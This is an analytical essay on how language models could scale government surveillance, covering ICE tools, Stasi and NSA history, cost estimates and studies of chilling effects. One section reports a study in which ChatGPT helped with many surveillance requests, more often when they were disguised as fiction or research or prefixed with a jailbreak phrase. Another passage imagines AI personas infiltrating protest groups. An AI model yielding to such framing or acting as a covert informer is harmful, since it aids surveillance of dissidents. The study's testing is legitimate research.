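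Phones, bank cards and apps made it practical to apply the first kind to everyone, since the records accumulate without anyone having to follow people around. The second kind still took too much labor. An agency might tap a million phones, but it could not hire enough people to listen to them all.

Schneier argues that language models remove this limit, because they summarise well and an agency can run as many copies as it can pay for. The agency could ask who has discussed a certain topic in the past month, whether someone told a suspect to do what he did, or who is planning to attend a protest. If it has kept last year's conversations, it could ask the same questions about them.

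Schneier seems to be right about what the models can do. They make mistakes, but mistakes matter less when forming a rough picture of what millions of people think than when preparing a criminal trial. Access to the words is a bigger obstacle. Schneier points out that smart speakers listen all the time but nobody is saving the conversations yet. End-to-end encryption, which makes a message readable only to the sender and the recipient, also leaves the phone company or app with nothing useful to hand over, so an agency has to break into the phone itself. Language models therefore extend spying to everyone whose words a company or agency already holds in readable form. For most people that includes years of email and social media posts, though perhaps not their most private conversations.

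The essay made a prediction, which *AI and Spying* (Schneier, 2026) repeats in a law journal, still describing mass spying as about to begin. The ICE tip line does not contradict this, because people send tips to ICE on purpose.

### What governments are known to be doing

Immigration enforcement in the United States provides some of the best evidence, partly because DHS has to publish its AI inventory. Law enforcement was the department's most common use of AI in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The inventory has had large gaps, however. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reports that it listed only 23 ICE AI tools in May 2024, while records that campaigners obtained through a lawsuit show about 42.

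Accounts of ELITE differ. DHS says its language models only extract addresses, that officers check the results, and that the system is therefore not "high-impact". 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which draws on internal ICE material, describes a map of potential deportation targets, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for their current address. Some of the addresses come from the federal health department, and Fortune (2026) reports that this data comes from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, concludes that the DHS inventory significantly understates what the product can do.

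Both descriptions may be accurate. The inventory covers only AI, and ordinary database software, which DHS had no duty to list, could do much of the linking in ELITE. If so, an inventory of AI systems is a poor guide to what an officer can find out with the app.

An ICE officer testified in an Oregon court in December 2025 that ELITE, a Palantir app, was "kind of like Google Maps" and drew on "all kinds of sources". The officer added that it could show an address as 100 per cent certain and still be wrong. The testimony appears in an April 2026 letter from members of Congress to DHS (Office of Rep. Goldman, 2026). *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) cites five ICE officials who said the app is standard on every deportation officer's phone. Some officers had it before passing their background checks, and DHS never published the privacy assessment that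 the law requires.

The data going into such systems is also growing. *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, 2026) describes an effort to connect data across ICE's separate branches, with twelve AI applications already in use. Records released in October 2026 show that ICE searched tens of millions of voter records for noncitizens, according to *Records show ICE reviewed tens of millions of voter records* (Cohen, Herb and Sneed, 2026). ICE shared voter data with Palantir, which was preparing to enter it into a surveillance tool, according to *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel’s Palantir, new documents show* (Knutson, 2026). *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* (Kimery, 2026) identifies the tool as ELITE. This is good evidence that ICE reviewed the records and that there was a plan to add voter data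 to ELITE, but it doesn't establish whether officers have used that data to decide whom to arrest.

DHS sent thousands of agents to Minneapolis in early 2026. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) reports that agents there used Mobile Fortify on people they met. Members of Congress, citing press reports, wrote that agents also scanned people who were only watching or protesting, some of whom turned out to be US citizens. In one video, an officer tells someone they will go into a "nice little database". ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told Congress that no database tracks US citizens, and Kristi Noem, then DHS secretary, denied that the department was creating one. The evidence for the scans is fairly strong, but the evidence for a database of protesters consists largely of remarks by officers in the street.

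ICE has planned to give a face-scanning app to other police forces, potentially more than a thousand agencies, according to *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026).

Evidence about how police use number-plate cameras is similarly limited. Flock, a private company, runs a large network of them for American police departments. *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026), written for the ACLU's Massachusetts branch, says that federal agencies often benefit when local police install this kind of equipment. *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* (Bondank, 2026) argues that Flock's system can track dissenters. It surely can, since tracking a car to a demonstration takes the same cameras as tracking one to a robbery, but finding out how often police do this would require their search logs. ICE has its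 own plate-reading AI, which DHS says identifies vehicle movements and patterns that investigators might otherwise miss. According to MeriTalk, DHS had not yet developed an adequate fail-safe for it.

Much less is public about intelligence agencies. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 study that concentrates on Britain, had to rely on leaks, procurement notices and official statements. The heads of the CIA and MI6 said publicly in 2024 that their agencies used AI to summarise and to find important information in large amounts of data. The British government also put another £330 million into a national-security technology fund in 2025, some of which may go to AI. From such evidence, Privacy International infers that the agencies can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships and predict people's movements. This is reasonable, because the same techniques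 are sold to marketing departments, but it only concerns what the agencies could do, and nobody outside them knows how many people they use these techniques on.

In China, the clearest examples predate the current language models. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in the Xinjiang region, reportedly links identity cards to physical characteristics and checks continuously for behaviour that the authorities regard as a sign of instability. Hussain, who summarises earlier research on it, adds that officials have sometimes acted on uncertain, probabilistic results. Another programme, Sharp Eyes, combines street cameras, plate readers and maps. (Whether such systems reduce protest is a separate matter.)

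There is also some evidence of newer tools. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that it traced to China. Their users had asked ChatGPT to debug a program for finding human-rights demonstrations on social media, and to write sales material promising that the results would go to Chinese authorities. The requests are well documented, but it is less certain that any official received the results, because the evidence for that is a sales pitch.

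### How readily ChatGPT helps

In an October 2026 study, Hussain tested how much surveillance help an ordinary user could get from ChatGPT. The study used 110 requests in seven categories, including planning camera networks, profiling individuals, writing monitoring software and inferring private traits. Half were plain requests and half were "jailbreaks", which disguise a request, for instance as fiction or research, to get round a model's safeguards. Between March and May 2026, each request was sent through the public website in a new session without logging in, and a person read every answer.

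ChatGPT gave substantive help on 33 of the 55 plain requests. When Hussain repeated the other 22 with a standard jailbreak phrase at the start, it helped with 8 more. It also helped with 40 of the 55 disguised requests. In a few cases it declined but then supplied a working, somewhat milder version.

Hussain developed the requests by trial and error on ChatGPT itself and says the rates describe only this set of requests, so 33 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT assists would-be spies. Eleven of the 55 plain requests were about disinformation and censorship rather than surveillance, and ChatGPT helped with only four of them. Without those eleven, the figure is 29 out of 44, or about two-thirds. Other requests were ordinary enough to have come from a shopping centre's security manager. Most of the answers were short, because the plain requests asked for a single paragraph or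 for code.

One person judged the answers, though two AI models given the same task matched that person's judgments 84.5 to 95.5 per cent of the time. OpenAI's website did not show which model was answering, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. Hussain also did not compare the answers with what a web search would have found. A skilled engineer probably gains little from them, as Hussain accepts. A government with few engineers might gain more, since it would get scattered material in one place and could ask follow-up questions.

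### A million false alarms

All these steps produce errors, which have a surprising effect when a government searches a whole population for a few people. Suppose that 1,000 people in a country of 100 million are organising against the government, and that software built to find them correctly classifies 99 per cent of organisers and 99 per cent of everyone else.

It flags 990 of the organisers and 1 per cent of the other 99,999,000 people, which is another 999,990. So the list has about a million names, and roughly one in a thousand is an organiser.

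The list is still useful to the police. Someone on it has a one-in-1,000 chance of being an organiser, compared with one in 100,000 for someone picked at random, so the software has made the search about a hundred times easier. But if checking one name takes an officer a day, checking them all would occupy about 4,500 officers for a year, and no careful judge would sign a warrant on a one-in-1,000 chance. Police who have to be right about each person can therefore do very little with such a list.

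A ruler who is willing to punish innocent people can use a system that flags 99 per cent of organisers and 1 per cent of everybody else. If the government cancels the passport of everyone flagged, organising is very risky and staying out of it is fairly safe, so the policy still deters people. But in a country of 100 million, about a million people who did nothing wrong now have a grievance, and so do their families. That might matter a great deal if the punishment is prison, and less if it is a job application that never gets a reply.

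The calculation changes if the government can cheaply have a language model go through the records of everyone on the list instead of sending officers. Suppose this second check and a third are also each right 99 per cent of the time, and that all three make their mistakes independently.

| Checks passed | Organisers still flagged | Others still flagged | Organisers as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
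| One | 990 | 999,990 | 0.1% |
| Two | 980 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Three | 970 | 100 | 91% |

After three checks, the list is short and mostly correct. That would spare nearly all the innocent people but also let a government act against its opponents one by one without alarming anyone else.

The weak point is the assumption that the two checks make independent errors. If the software flagged a labour historian because she writes about strikes, a second model reading the same messages will probably make the same mistake. A useful second check needs different evidence, such as where she goes or whom she meets, which gives an agency a reason to keep linking records.

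The 99 per cent accuracy figure is also a high estimate. Organisers change how they talk once they know software is monitoring them, and a government has few confirmed cases to test the software on, so it may not know how accurate the first check is. At 80 per cent accuracy, the first list would include 20 million people.

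## The objection that states could already do this

Governments watched whole populations and political movements long before modern AI. East Germany used informers and index cards, the FBI used wiretaps and burglary, and the NSA used fairly ordinary databases. North Korea still relies heavily on neighbours who report on one another. A sceptic can conclude that AI changes little. On this view, a state can already watch its people if it has the will to do so, police who will act on what it learns and no law in the way, and a language model will not provide any of these where they are missing.

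### Surveillance before language models

By the 1980s East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, was the largest secret police force per capita in the world, according to Gieseke's *The History of the Stasi*. It employed 90,000 people full-time in a country of about 16 million. The historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk estimated that 40,000 to 50,000 of them worked on surveillance itself (cited in Spiekermann 2014, *The Stasi at Home and Abroad*).

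Historians disagree about how many informers there were. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the usual figure of about 189,000 in 1989, or one East German in a hundred. Some 173,000 of these worked for the Stasi's defensive branches rather than its foreign espionage service, according to the archive's website, Stasi-Mediathek. Kowalczuk thinks the total is far too high, because recruiters under pressure exaggerated and some people appear in more than one category. An internal report from 1988 listed only 109,281 informers. East Germany had about 13 million adults, so one adult in 65 was a Stasi officer or informer on the lower count, and one in 47 on the higher. The second ratio is close to the one in fifty given in *The Stasi*, another history of the service.

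Some informers were very well placed. The lawyer Wolfgang Schnur defended dissidents and sometimes prayed with them. He had worked for the Stasi since 1964. In 1988, while two of his clients were under arrest, he met his case officer almost every night and passed on what the clients had told him in confidence. Gieseke recounts that Schnur went on to lead Democratic Awakening, one of the new opposition parties of 1989. The leading candidate of the Social Democrats, another of those parties, was also an informer.

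The Stasi therefore knew its opponents in detail. In a report of 1 June 1989, it counted about 160 opposition groups, including 35 peace circles, 39 ecological groups and 3 circles of physicians. It estimated their total strength at 2,500 people, with 600 in leading positions and a "hard core" of about 60, several of whom it named. The Berlin Wall opened five months later. This case helps the sceptic because it suggests that a state can watch a whole society without AI and that doing so may not keep its rulers in power.

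Democracies also surveilled people on a large scale. Spiekermann cites research by Josef Foschepoth, who found that agencies in West Germany seized more than 109 million items of post between 1955 and 1972, or about 17,000 a day. In 1955 they also monitored more than 5 million telephone calls.

In the United States, the FBI ran secret campaigns called COINTELPRO from 1956 to 1971, first against the Communist Party and later against the civil-rights and anti-war movements, among others. In 1964, FBI agents anonymously sent Martin Luther King recordings of his private life and a letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself. A Senate committee under Frank Church reported in 1976 that FBI headquarters had built up more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. At one point the bureau had also listed at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency.

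The NSA's collection of American phone records after 2001 covered far more people and produced much less useful intelligence. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined the programme after Edward Snowden exposed it, and received classified briefings. Its chairman told Congress that the board had found no threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

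Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one, but the NSA still received 434 million call records in 2018, covering more than 19 million phone numbers, according to PCLOB. The results were no better. Fifteen intelligence reports drew on these records between 2015 and 2019, and only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. One of the two led to an investigation, and the other produced nothing further (Setzer, 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail Records Program*). The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019 over compliance concerns.

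North Korea, which one family has ruled since 1948, manages with a simpler system. Each household belongs to a neighbourhood unit whose leader monitors visitors and reports to the authorities, and people need permission to travel.

### What held each state back

All these governments watched many people, but different things stopped them from doing more. A government may lack information, staff to interpret it, or police and soldiers willing to act on it. The law may also forbid it from going further, or its rulers may not want to. AI plainly helps with the shortages of information and staff. Claims that it also gives rulers more force, weakens the law or changes what they want to do need separate arguments.

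The Stasi had plenty of information about organised dissidents in 1989 but few ways to stop them. From the 1970s it relied less on open violence and more on *Zersetzung* ("decomposition"), which meant secretly destroying someone psychologically. Some scholars whom Spiekermann discusses argue that the Stasi lacked the resources to do this on a large scale, and that *Zersetzung* directly affected only 1,000 to 10,000 people. According to the June 1989 report, whenever the authorities got rid of some groups, an equal number of new ones appeared.

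More staff might have helped with that, but probably not with the crisis that autumn. Spiekermann describes party leaders who wanted their beliefs confirmed, and an intelligence service that wrote its reports to suit the party line. In the June report, the Stasi blamed the opposition largely on NATO countries and listed West German journalists who had supposedly inspired it. A language model told to look for Western subversion in the same files would no doubt have reported finding it. In the end, Spiekermann writes, the Stasi "simply surrendered". He concludes that intelligence services can prolong the life of a regime but cannot really stop people from losing trust in its leaders.

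The Stasi may still have known too little about everyone else. Its figure of 2,500 left out sympathisers, and when about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, nearly all of them must have been outside the 160 groups. Even with its informers, the service could not follow what 16 million people were saying at work and at home. If it had been able to, the government might have made concessions or arrested more people earlier. Nobody can say whether either would have saved the government.

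Staff limited the FBI more directly. Somebody had to listen to each wiretap and handle each informer, so the bureau concentrated on movements it considered dangerous and left most Americans alone. The law did little to restrain it, since much of what it did was illegal. COINTELPRO ended because it was exposed. In March 1971 burglars stole files from a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent them to newspapers, and the bureau's director, J. Edgar Hoover, closed the programme the following month. Language models could have done much of the listening, but they would not have prevented the burglary. The FBI also had a list of people to detain in an emergency, and a shortage of names was not the reason it never rounded them up.

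Spiekermann writes that Western and Eastern intelligence services differed only in degree. This seems wrong about the law. The Stasi had its own remand prisons, and judges and prosecutors worked in its service. FBI agents who wanted to put someone in prison had to persuade a court they did not control, which is partly why they resorted to anonymous letters.

The NSA had more records than it could use. An analyst could start with one suspicious phone number and follow the chain of contacts for three steps. If each phone had 100 contacts, with no overlap, that would lead to about a million numbers. From 2012 the NSA had software that ran such searches automatically and stored the results, but it could not have had people investigate a million numbers for every suspect. The NSA also faced a legal limit, because one of 22 designated officials first had to find reasonable grounds for linking the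 starting number to terrorism.

AI would make the most obvious difference where a state has more data than it can analyse. James Ball, a journalist who covered the Snowden documents for the *Guardian*, writes in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that the NSA, whose ambition was to "collect it all", was gathering data faster than it could analyse it.

The objection is most convincing for North Korea, which already has obedient police, neighbours who watch each other and no independent courts. AI might save its rulers some labour without giving them much more control. The objection is much less convincing for governments that have extensive records but few people to read them, such as most wealthy democracies and many autocracies that could never recruit one adult in fifty as an informant.

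### The cost of reading everything

A rough calculation shows the size of the change. Suppose a country has 100 million people who each produce 10,000 words a day. That is more than most people write, but it is plausible if transcripts of their speech are included. The total is a trillion words a day.

Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours without a break gets through 120,000 words, so reading everything would take about 8.3 million full-time readers. A secret police as large as the Stasi relative to population would have 500,000 to 600,000 staff in a country of this size. Even if all of them did nothing but read, the country would need about fifteen times as many.

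Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a trillion English words comes to about 1.3 trillion tokens. At $0.10 per million tokens, roughly what companies charged to use their cheapest models in 2025, reading everything would cost $130,000 a day. That comes to about $47 million a year, or less than 50 cents per person. Human readers paid $20,000 a year would cost about $167 billion a year, some 3,500 times as much.

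The cheapest models miss things. With a more expensive model, at $5 per million tokens, the same reading would cost $6.5 million a day, or about $2.4 billion a year. A government could instead have the cheap model read everything and use the expensive one only for the most interesting 1 per cent of the text, which would add just $65,000 a day. Written output costs more per token than reading, but there is much less of it. A daily 100-word summary on each person, at $0.40 per million tokens, would add about $5,000 a day.

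The sum leaves out most of what a real system would need:

- The government has to obtain the words, including encrypted messages and conversations that nothing records at present.
- Speech has to become text, and the government has to store all of it, link it to the right people and protect it from thieves.
- Officials will want to ask new questions about old records, which means paying to read some of them again.
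- The models will make mistakes, and somebody has to check the results and act on them.

The last of these could easily cost more than the reading. In the earlier example of a search that flags a million people, spending a day checking each name would occupy about 4,500 officers for a year. At $50,000 each, they would cost $225 million, nearly five times as much as the cheap model. Cheap reading therefore moves the staff shortage to the next step, where officials decide what to do about the people on the list. Software that could also do that work would matter a great deal, partly because officials sometimes refuse to do it.

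Even so, the calculation is a serious problem for the claim that states could already do this. The Stasi could read the letters of people who interested it, and its informers could report on many others, but no secret police could read everything that everyone wrote every day. A government that holds the text can now do so for less than the Stasi must have spent on salaries.

### Whether more reading brings more knowledge

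A sceptic can accept the arithmetic and still doubt that the reading would be useful. Schneier and Cohn argue that nobody has shown that mass surveillance works. The American security agencies have never fully accounted for what their programmes cost and achieved, or shown that they stopped attacks that other methods would have missed. The success stories the NSA offers tend to prove unconvincing when examined. Schneier and Cohn make a similar criticism of the police and the companies that supply them. Flock, the number-plate camera company, counts each hit in its database as though it had solved a crime.

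The phone-records programme gives this argument a good deal of support. Ball writes that, after spending billions of dollars, the NSA could show Congress only that the system had helped catch someone who donated $8,500 to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab. Medine says the records mostly duplicated what the FBI was finding out for itself, so a shortage of analysts does not fully explain the poor results. Better software does not help much if investigators already have the useful facts, or if the plotters never used the phones.

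However, these reviews concern the search for terrorists, who are few and take care to hide. A ruler who wants to stop a strike faces an easier problem, because strikers are far more numerous and have to tell people when to stay at home. The ruler can also tolerate more mistakes than a court can. The records in these programmes contained no conversations, so the poor results are weak evidence about what an agency could learn by reading messages. The reviews do show that a huge collection can be nearly useless for its official purpose, and anyone who claims that AI has changed this should be able to point to results.

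Agencies also compete and withhold information from one another. Before September 11, the CIA knew that two of the future hijackers had links to al-Qaeda and failed to tell the FBI in time that they might be in the United States. A language model cannot search a file that another agency refuses to share. But this obstacle depends on senior officials tolerating it, and ICE's recent work to connect its branches' data suggests that determined leaders can make some progress.

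Government incompetence may also protect people for a while. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Ball that Americans owe this "brief period of endurance of individual liberal rights" solely to "the good fortune of incompetence". Relying on this for long would be unwise, because an agency that cannot design a good system may be able to buy one, and a badly run system can hurt people even when it does not make the government better informed.

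Lastly, the sceptic argues that the abuses people feared after Snowden seem not to have happened. Medine told Congress that the board had seen no evidence that the NSA used the phone records for anything except counterterrorism. The agency had broken its rules several times, but generally by accident, because the programme was so large and complicated. Ball himself calls mass surveillance "the dog that never barked" as a threat to civil liberties. He notes that London is full of cameras and life there goes on much as before.

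This is evidence that people who predicted an American police state within a few years of 2013 should probably take seriously. But it covers one agency in a period when courts, newspapers and Congress were paying attention, and the board could report only what it saw. COINTELPRO ran for fifteen years before the public learned of it. Medine also did not treat the lack of abuse as a reason to keep the programme. He thought there was a more than theoretical danger that officials would use the records to blackmail or intimidate people, given what American agencies had done with personal information in the twentieth century, and the board recommended shutting the programme down.

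### What stands in the way now

Ball thinks critics of mass surveillance mostly complained that it did not work as intended and so cast suspicion on innocent people. The public, in his view, was unconcerned because agencies had more data than they could handle and nobody was watching the cameras. He thinks this excuse no longer holds because the technology now exists, so whether a country has all-pervasive surveillance is a matter of "policy and budget priorities alone".

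To illustrate this, he imagines federal agents arriving in an American city whose residents are organising against them. The government has already bought data that ties anonymous social media accounts to real names. For months, the FBI has also been running hundreds of AI personas with local posting histories, supposedly to look for foreign interference. The personas have joined the Signal and Telegram groups where residents plan protests, so the government knows the meeting places before anyone sets out. Face-recognition systems alert the police when particular people cross a line, and mass arrests follow.

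The personas are the most interesting part of the story because they get around encryption. Encryption stops outsiders from intercepting a group's messages, but an informer inside the group can still read them. The Stasi needed years to cultivate an informer like Schnur, who informed on his own clients. If software can do the same job, an agency could place an informer in thousands of groups at once. But Ball presents this as a near-future hypothetical, and it depends on strangers being able to join. Protesters who admit only people they have met in person would be much harder to infiltrate, though they would also find it harder to gather a crowd.

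Ball is too quick to say that only policy and budgets remain as obstacles. Existing models could probably do most of the separate tasks in his story, but building a system that does all of them reliably for a whole country is a large engineering project, and governments often fail at those. "Policy" would also have to include courts that might throw out the arrests, companies that might refuse to sell the data, and officers who might not carry out the orders.

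On that broad reading, Ball and the sceptic nearly agree, since both think that law, will and force now decide how closely a government watches its people. The sceptic is reassured by the belief that this was always so, but the history suggests that a shortage of staff also limited surveillance. The FBI broke the law for years, and most Americans were protected mainly because it had too few agents to watch them. No legislature enacted that protection, so it could disappear without a vote. A system like East Germany's needed tens of thousands of salaries, which someone had to approve and others could count. At $130,000 a day, an agency that already held the messages might pay for AI to read them out of an ordinary software budget, and might never have to ask its overseers.

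## What people lose when they are watched

A government that uses software to read everyone's messages will never question or arrest most of the people who wrote them. Philosophers and lawyers have three main accounts of what those people still lose: control over information about themselves, the freedom to act without worrying about who might see, and independence from somebody else's power.

### Three accounts of the harm

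Imagine an agency that reads everyone's messages in secret. Its officials are kind, they never use what they learn, and nobody ever finds out.

On the control account, privacy means deciding who knows what about you. A woman may message her sister about a miscarriage and not tell her employer. If an official reads the message, she has lost some control, even if she never notices. That loss may matter even if it makes no difference to her life. Most people think a man who hides a camera in a bedroom wrongs the people he films, even if they never discover it. It is less clear whether she loses any control if only software reads the message and no official ever sees the result.

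Surveillance has a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech or action because they think they may be watched. Surveillance that nobody knows about has no such effect. If chilling were the only harm, a government could prevent it by hiding its surveillance better, and Edward Snowden would have caused the harm by revealing what the NSA was doing.

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a third account, based on domination. He holds that a person is unfree under a power that could interfere in their life at will, even if it never does, just as a slave with a kind master is unfree. On this view, the agency dominates people if its officials could use the messages against them and nobody could stop it. Having kind officials does not help much, because they may change their minds or retire. Reliable courts and overseers would help, which explains why the same database can be much more dangerous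 in one country than in another. But almost any police force could abuse somebody, so this account has to treat domination as a matter of degree.

The control and domination accounts seem right that the secret agency does something wrong, and the domination account is closest to the worry about concentrated power. But researchers have mostly studied the chilling effect, because it changes what people do.

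### Readers and searchers after Snowden

People rarely say what they have decided not to read, so it is hard to study how surveillance changes their reading. Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 gave researchers an unusual opportunity to study this, because millions of people learned about the NSA's surveillance at about the same time.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney studied how Wikipedia traffic changed after the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance. He examined 48 English-language articles on topics such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, which matched a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The articles had 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the disclosures, and the gap between them showed an immediate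 drop in views of almost 30 per cent.

The article on Hamas, which readers had rushed to during fighting in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014, made a large difference to this result. Without it, the immediate drop was just under 20 per cent. Views started to rise again after the drop when the article was included, but when it was left out, they went from growing by about 30,000 a month before June 2013 to shrinking by about 33,000 a month afterwards. The evidence for a sudden drop is therefore much better than the evidence for a lasting one.

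Penney also looked at 25 articles about security agencies, which probably attract similar readers but are less likely to make them nervous. Views of these articles hardly changed in June 2013, while views of the 31 most sensitive terrorism articles fell by more than a quarter. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in The Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, notes that the view counts covered only desktop computers, and readers were moving to phones. That shift should have affected both groups of articles, so comparing them reduces this problem. Other news is harder to rule out as a cause. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have sent extra readers to the terrorism articles, and part of the later fall may be their interest fading.

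The effect on Google searches was smaller. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) had people rate 282 search terms for sensitivity, then compared how often users in eleven countries searched for them before and after the disclosures. American searches for terms that might interest the government fell by about 5 per cent. Tucker had not expected to find an effect, according to Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, but her co-author, who ran an advocacy group, had thought there might be one. A later version of the study covered 41 countries and also found fewer searches for personally sensitive terms.

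Most Americans said they had carried on as before. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 25 per cent of those who had heard of the surveillance programmes had changed their use of technology "somewhat" or "a great deal". This finding is compatible with a 5 per cent fall in sensitive searches, since many people never make such searches and those who do may give up only a few.

### Experiments on self-censorship

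An experiment can separate the effect of surveillance from that of other news, because the researcher randomly chooses whom to remind of it. In 2015 Elizabeth Stoycheff of Wayne State University had about half of a group of 255 Americans read a reminder that the NSA monitors citizens online. She then showed the whole group an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes on the Islamic State and asked how willing they would be to comment on it, share it or like it.

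On average, the reminder of surveillance made no difference to whether people spoke up. It did affect people who thought the surveillance was justified and that they had nothing to hide. Quartz's *Research finds that government surveillance has a chilling effect on online discourse* explains that they spoke up when they thought most people agreed with them and kept quiet when they thought they were in a minority. People who merely tolerated surveillance reacted similarly but less strongly, according to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*. This fits Penney's (2022) theory that chilling effects come from social conformity rather than fear of legal trouble. But the sample was small, and effects that appear only in some subgroups are often due to chance.

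*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 827 internet users in Switzerland received 19 news articles over six weeks. Each article had two versions, one of which mentioned data collection, and the researchers chose between them at random. For example, one version reported on new abortion bans in American states, while the other described women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared someone might use the data against them.

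After reading about data collection, participants were less comfortable giving an opinion on the topic, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Their odds of searching for information about it fell by 13 per cent, and their odds of answering a personal question fell by 23 per cent.

Festic and colleagues describe these effects as small, and they may also be short-lived. Participants who happened to receive more of the data-collection articles were somewhat less comfortable searching, but not significantly less comfortable giving opinions or personal details. But nearly everyone received a similar mix, so the experiment could easily have missed a lasting effect. It also measured only the effect of one more reminder on people who already live with constant data collection. In later discussions with 33 participants, some said they held back more in ordinary life than in the study, which was run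 by a university they trusted.

The evidence on who holds back most is mixed. *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (Slate, 2017) describes a survey in which Penney found stronger effects on women and younger people. In the Swiss experiment, women and older people were less comfortable online to begin with, but the study found no consistent evidence that the articles affected them more than others.

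Some studies have found no chilling effect. Festic and colleagues list one in which teaching 500 Austrian students about data collection and privacy did not significantly change their behaviour. They also list one that surveyed 504 people in Hong Kong twice and found that the national security law had no direct effect on what they expressed on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but this fear led them to guard their privacy and participate more in politics. That result may be too optimistic, since people who had fled or gone to prison would have been hard to survey.

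Reminders of surveillance therefore seem to have a real but modest effect on people in democracies who have no particular reason to fear the police.

### Living with a watcher people fear

*The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) examines life under governments that punish their critics, which Swiss internet users cannot tell us much about. It draws on interviews with 44 people, 32 in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe, including opposition politicians, journalists and human-rights workers. All of them knew or strongly suspected that their government had watched them.

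The interviewees overwhelmingly said that they censored themselves, that people avoided anyone they thought was under surveillance, and that members of their groups had stopped trusting one another. This loss of trust made it harder to organise. The accounts from the two countries were very similar. But Murray and colleagues chose people who were likely targets of surveillance, so the interviews do not show how common these reactions are among everyone else. It is also hard to separate the fear of being watched from the fear of its consequences.

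*We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the opening chapter of a book by Penney, describes an American case that raises the same problem. In August 2020 dozens of New York police officers surrounded the home of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist, apparently because he had used a megaphone at a protest. The police later confirmed using face recognition in the investigation. A court case against him collapsed, but Ingram scaled back his activism and turned down a dream job. The software may have helped the police find him, but the officers at his door probably did more to frighten him.

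Researchers have used East Germany to study whether such effects outlast the surveillance. The Stasi's district offices decided how many informers to recruit, but the districts had no power to make laws and otherwise carried out orders from Berlin. Neighbouring counties on either side of a district border could therefore be much alike except in how closely the Stasi watched them. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compared such counties using a household survey that followed people after reunification in 1990.

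People who had lived among more informers trusted strangers less and were less interested in politics. Lichter and colleagues estimated that raising the density of informers by one standard deviation, or more than a third of the average density, lowered the probability of voting by 4.5 percentage points and monthly income by 84 euros. It also raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. The political effects were present immediately after reunification, while the economic ones became clear by the mid-1990s. The effects partly faded in the 2000s, but the economic ones remained at the end of that decade.

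This is good evidence that surveillance can do lasting harm, but it depends heavily on the border comparison. Across East Germany as a whole, people from counties with more informers were slightly more trusting. Lichter and colleagues suggest that the Stasi may have placed more informers where people were already more trusting and politically active.

AI might damage trust differently than human informers did. Stasi informers were often friends or colleagues, and someone who learns that a friend betrayed them has good reason to trust people less. Someone who learns that a program read their email might instead come to distrust the government or the phone company. But if agencies used AI personas as informers, people could again lose trust in each other, because nobody online could be sure who was real.

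### Perfect enforcement and social progress

In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (July 2026), Schneier and Penney argue that AI surveillance could prevent a society from correcting its moral mistakes. They imagine a system that enforces every rule the way a speed camera enforces the speed limit. It would detect someone littering or jaywalking, add the offence to their official record and fine them on the spot. They cite a Chinese man who had failed to repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised his face, and an electronic billboard displayed his name with a message that he was untrustworthy.

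Schneier and Penney's main examples of moral change are same-sex relationships and the recreational use of marijuana. Both were once illegal, and most people thought them immoral. Many people came to accept them while they were still illegal, and eventually the law changed too. They think this required a counterculture that could experiment and show everyone else that morality could change. People who know a gay couple can see that the relationship does no harm, but the couple has to be able to break the law without being caught, and few people will dare to try if the police catch everyone.

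The chance of getting caught matters a great deal. Suppose someone smokes marijuana once a week, and the police notice one time in a thousand. On average, it would take the police about nineteen years to notice. If they notice half the time, they will probably do so within two weeks. The small effects in the Swiss experiment are therefore weak evidence against Schneier and Penney, who worry about near-certain punishment as well as unease.

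Schneier and Penney go too far in suggesting that social progress could become "impossible", because people also change laws by arguing openly. Campaigners for legal marijuana could point to medical research and to places that had already legalised it. Reform can also come from above. Even East Germany decriminalised sex between adult men in 1968, a year before West Germany did. Still, an argument is harder to win when the people it concerns can't safely identify themselves, and reform from above depends on what the rulers want.

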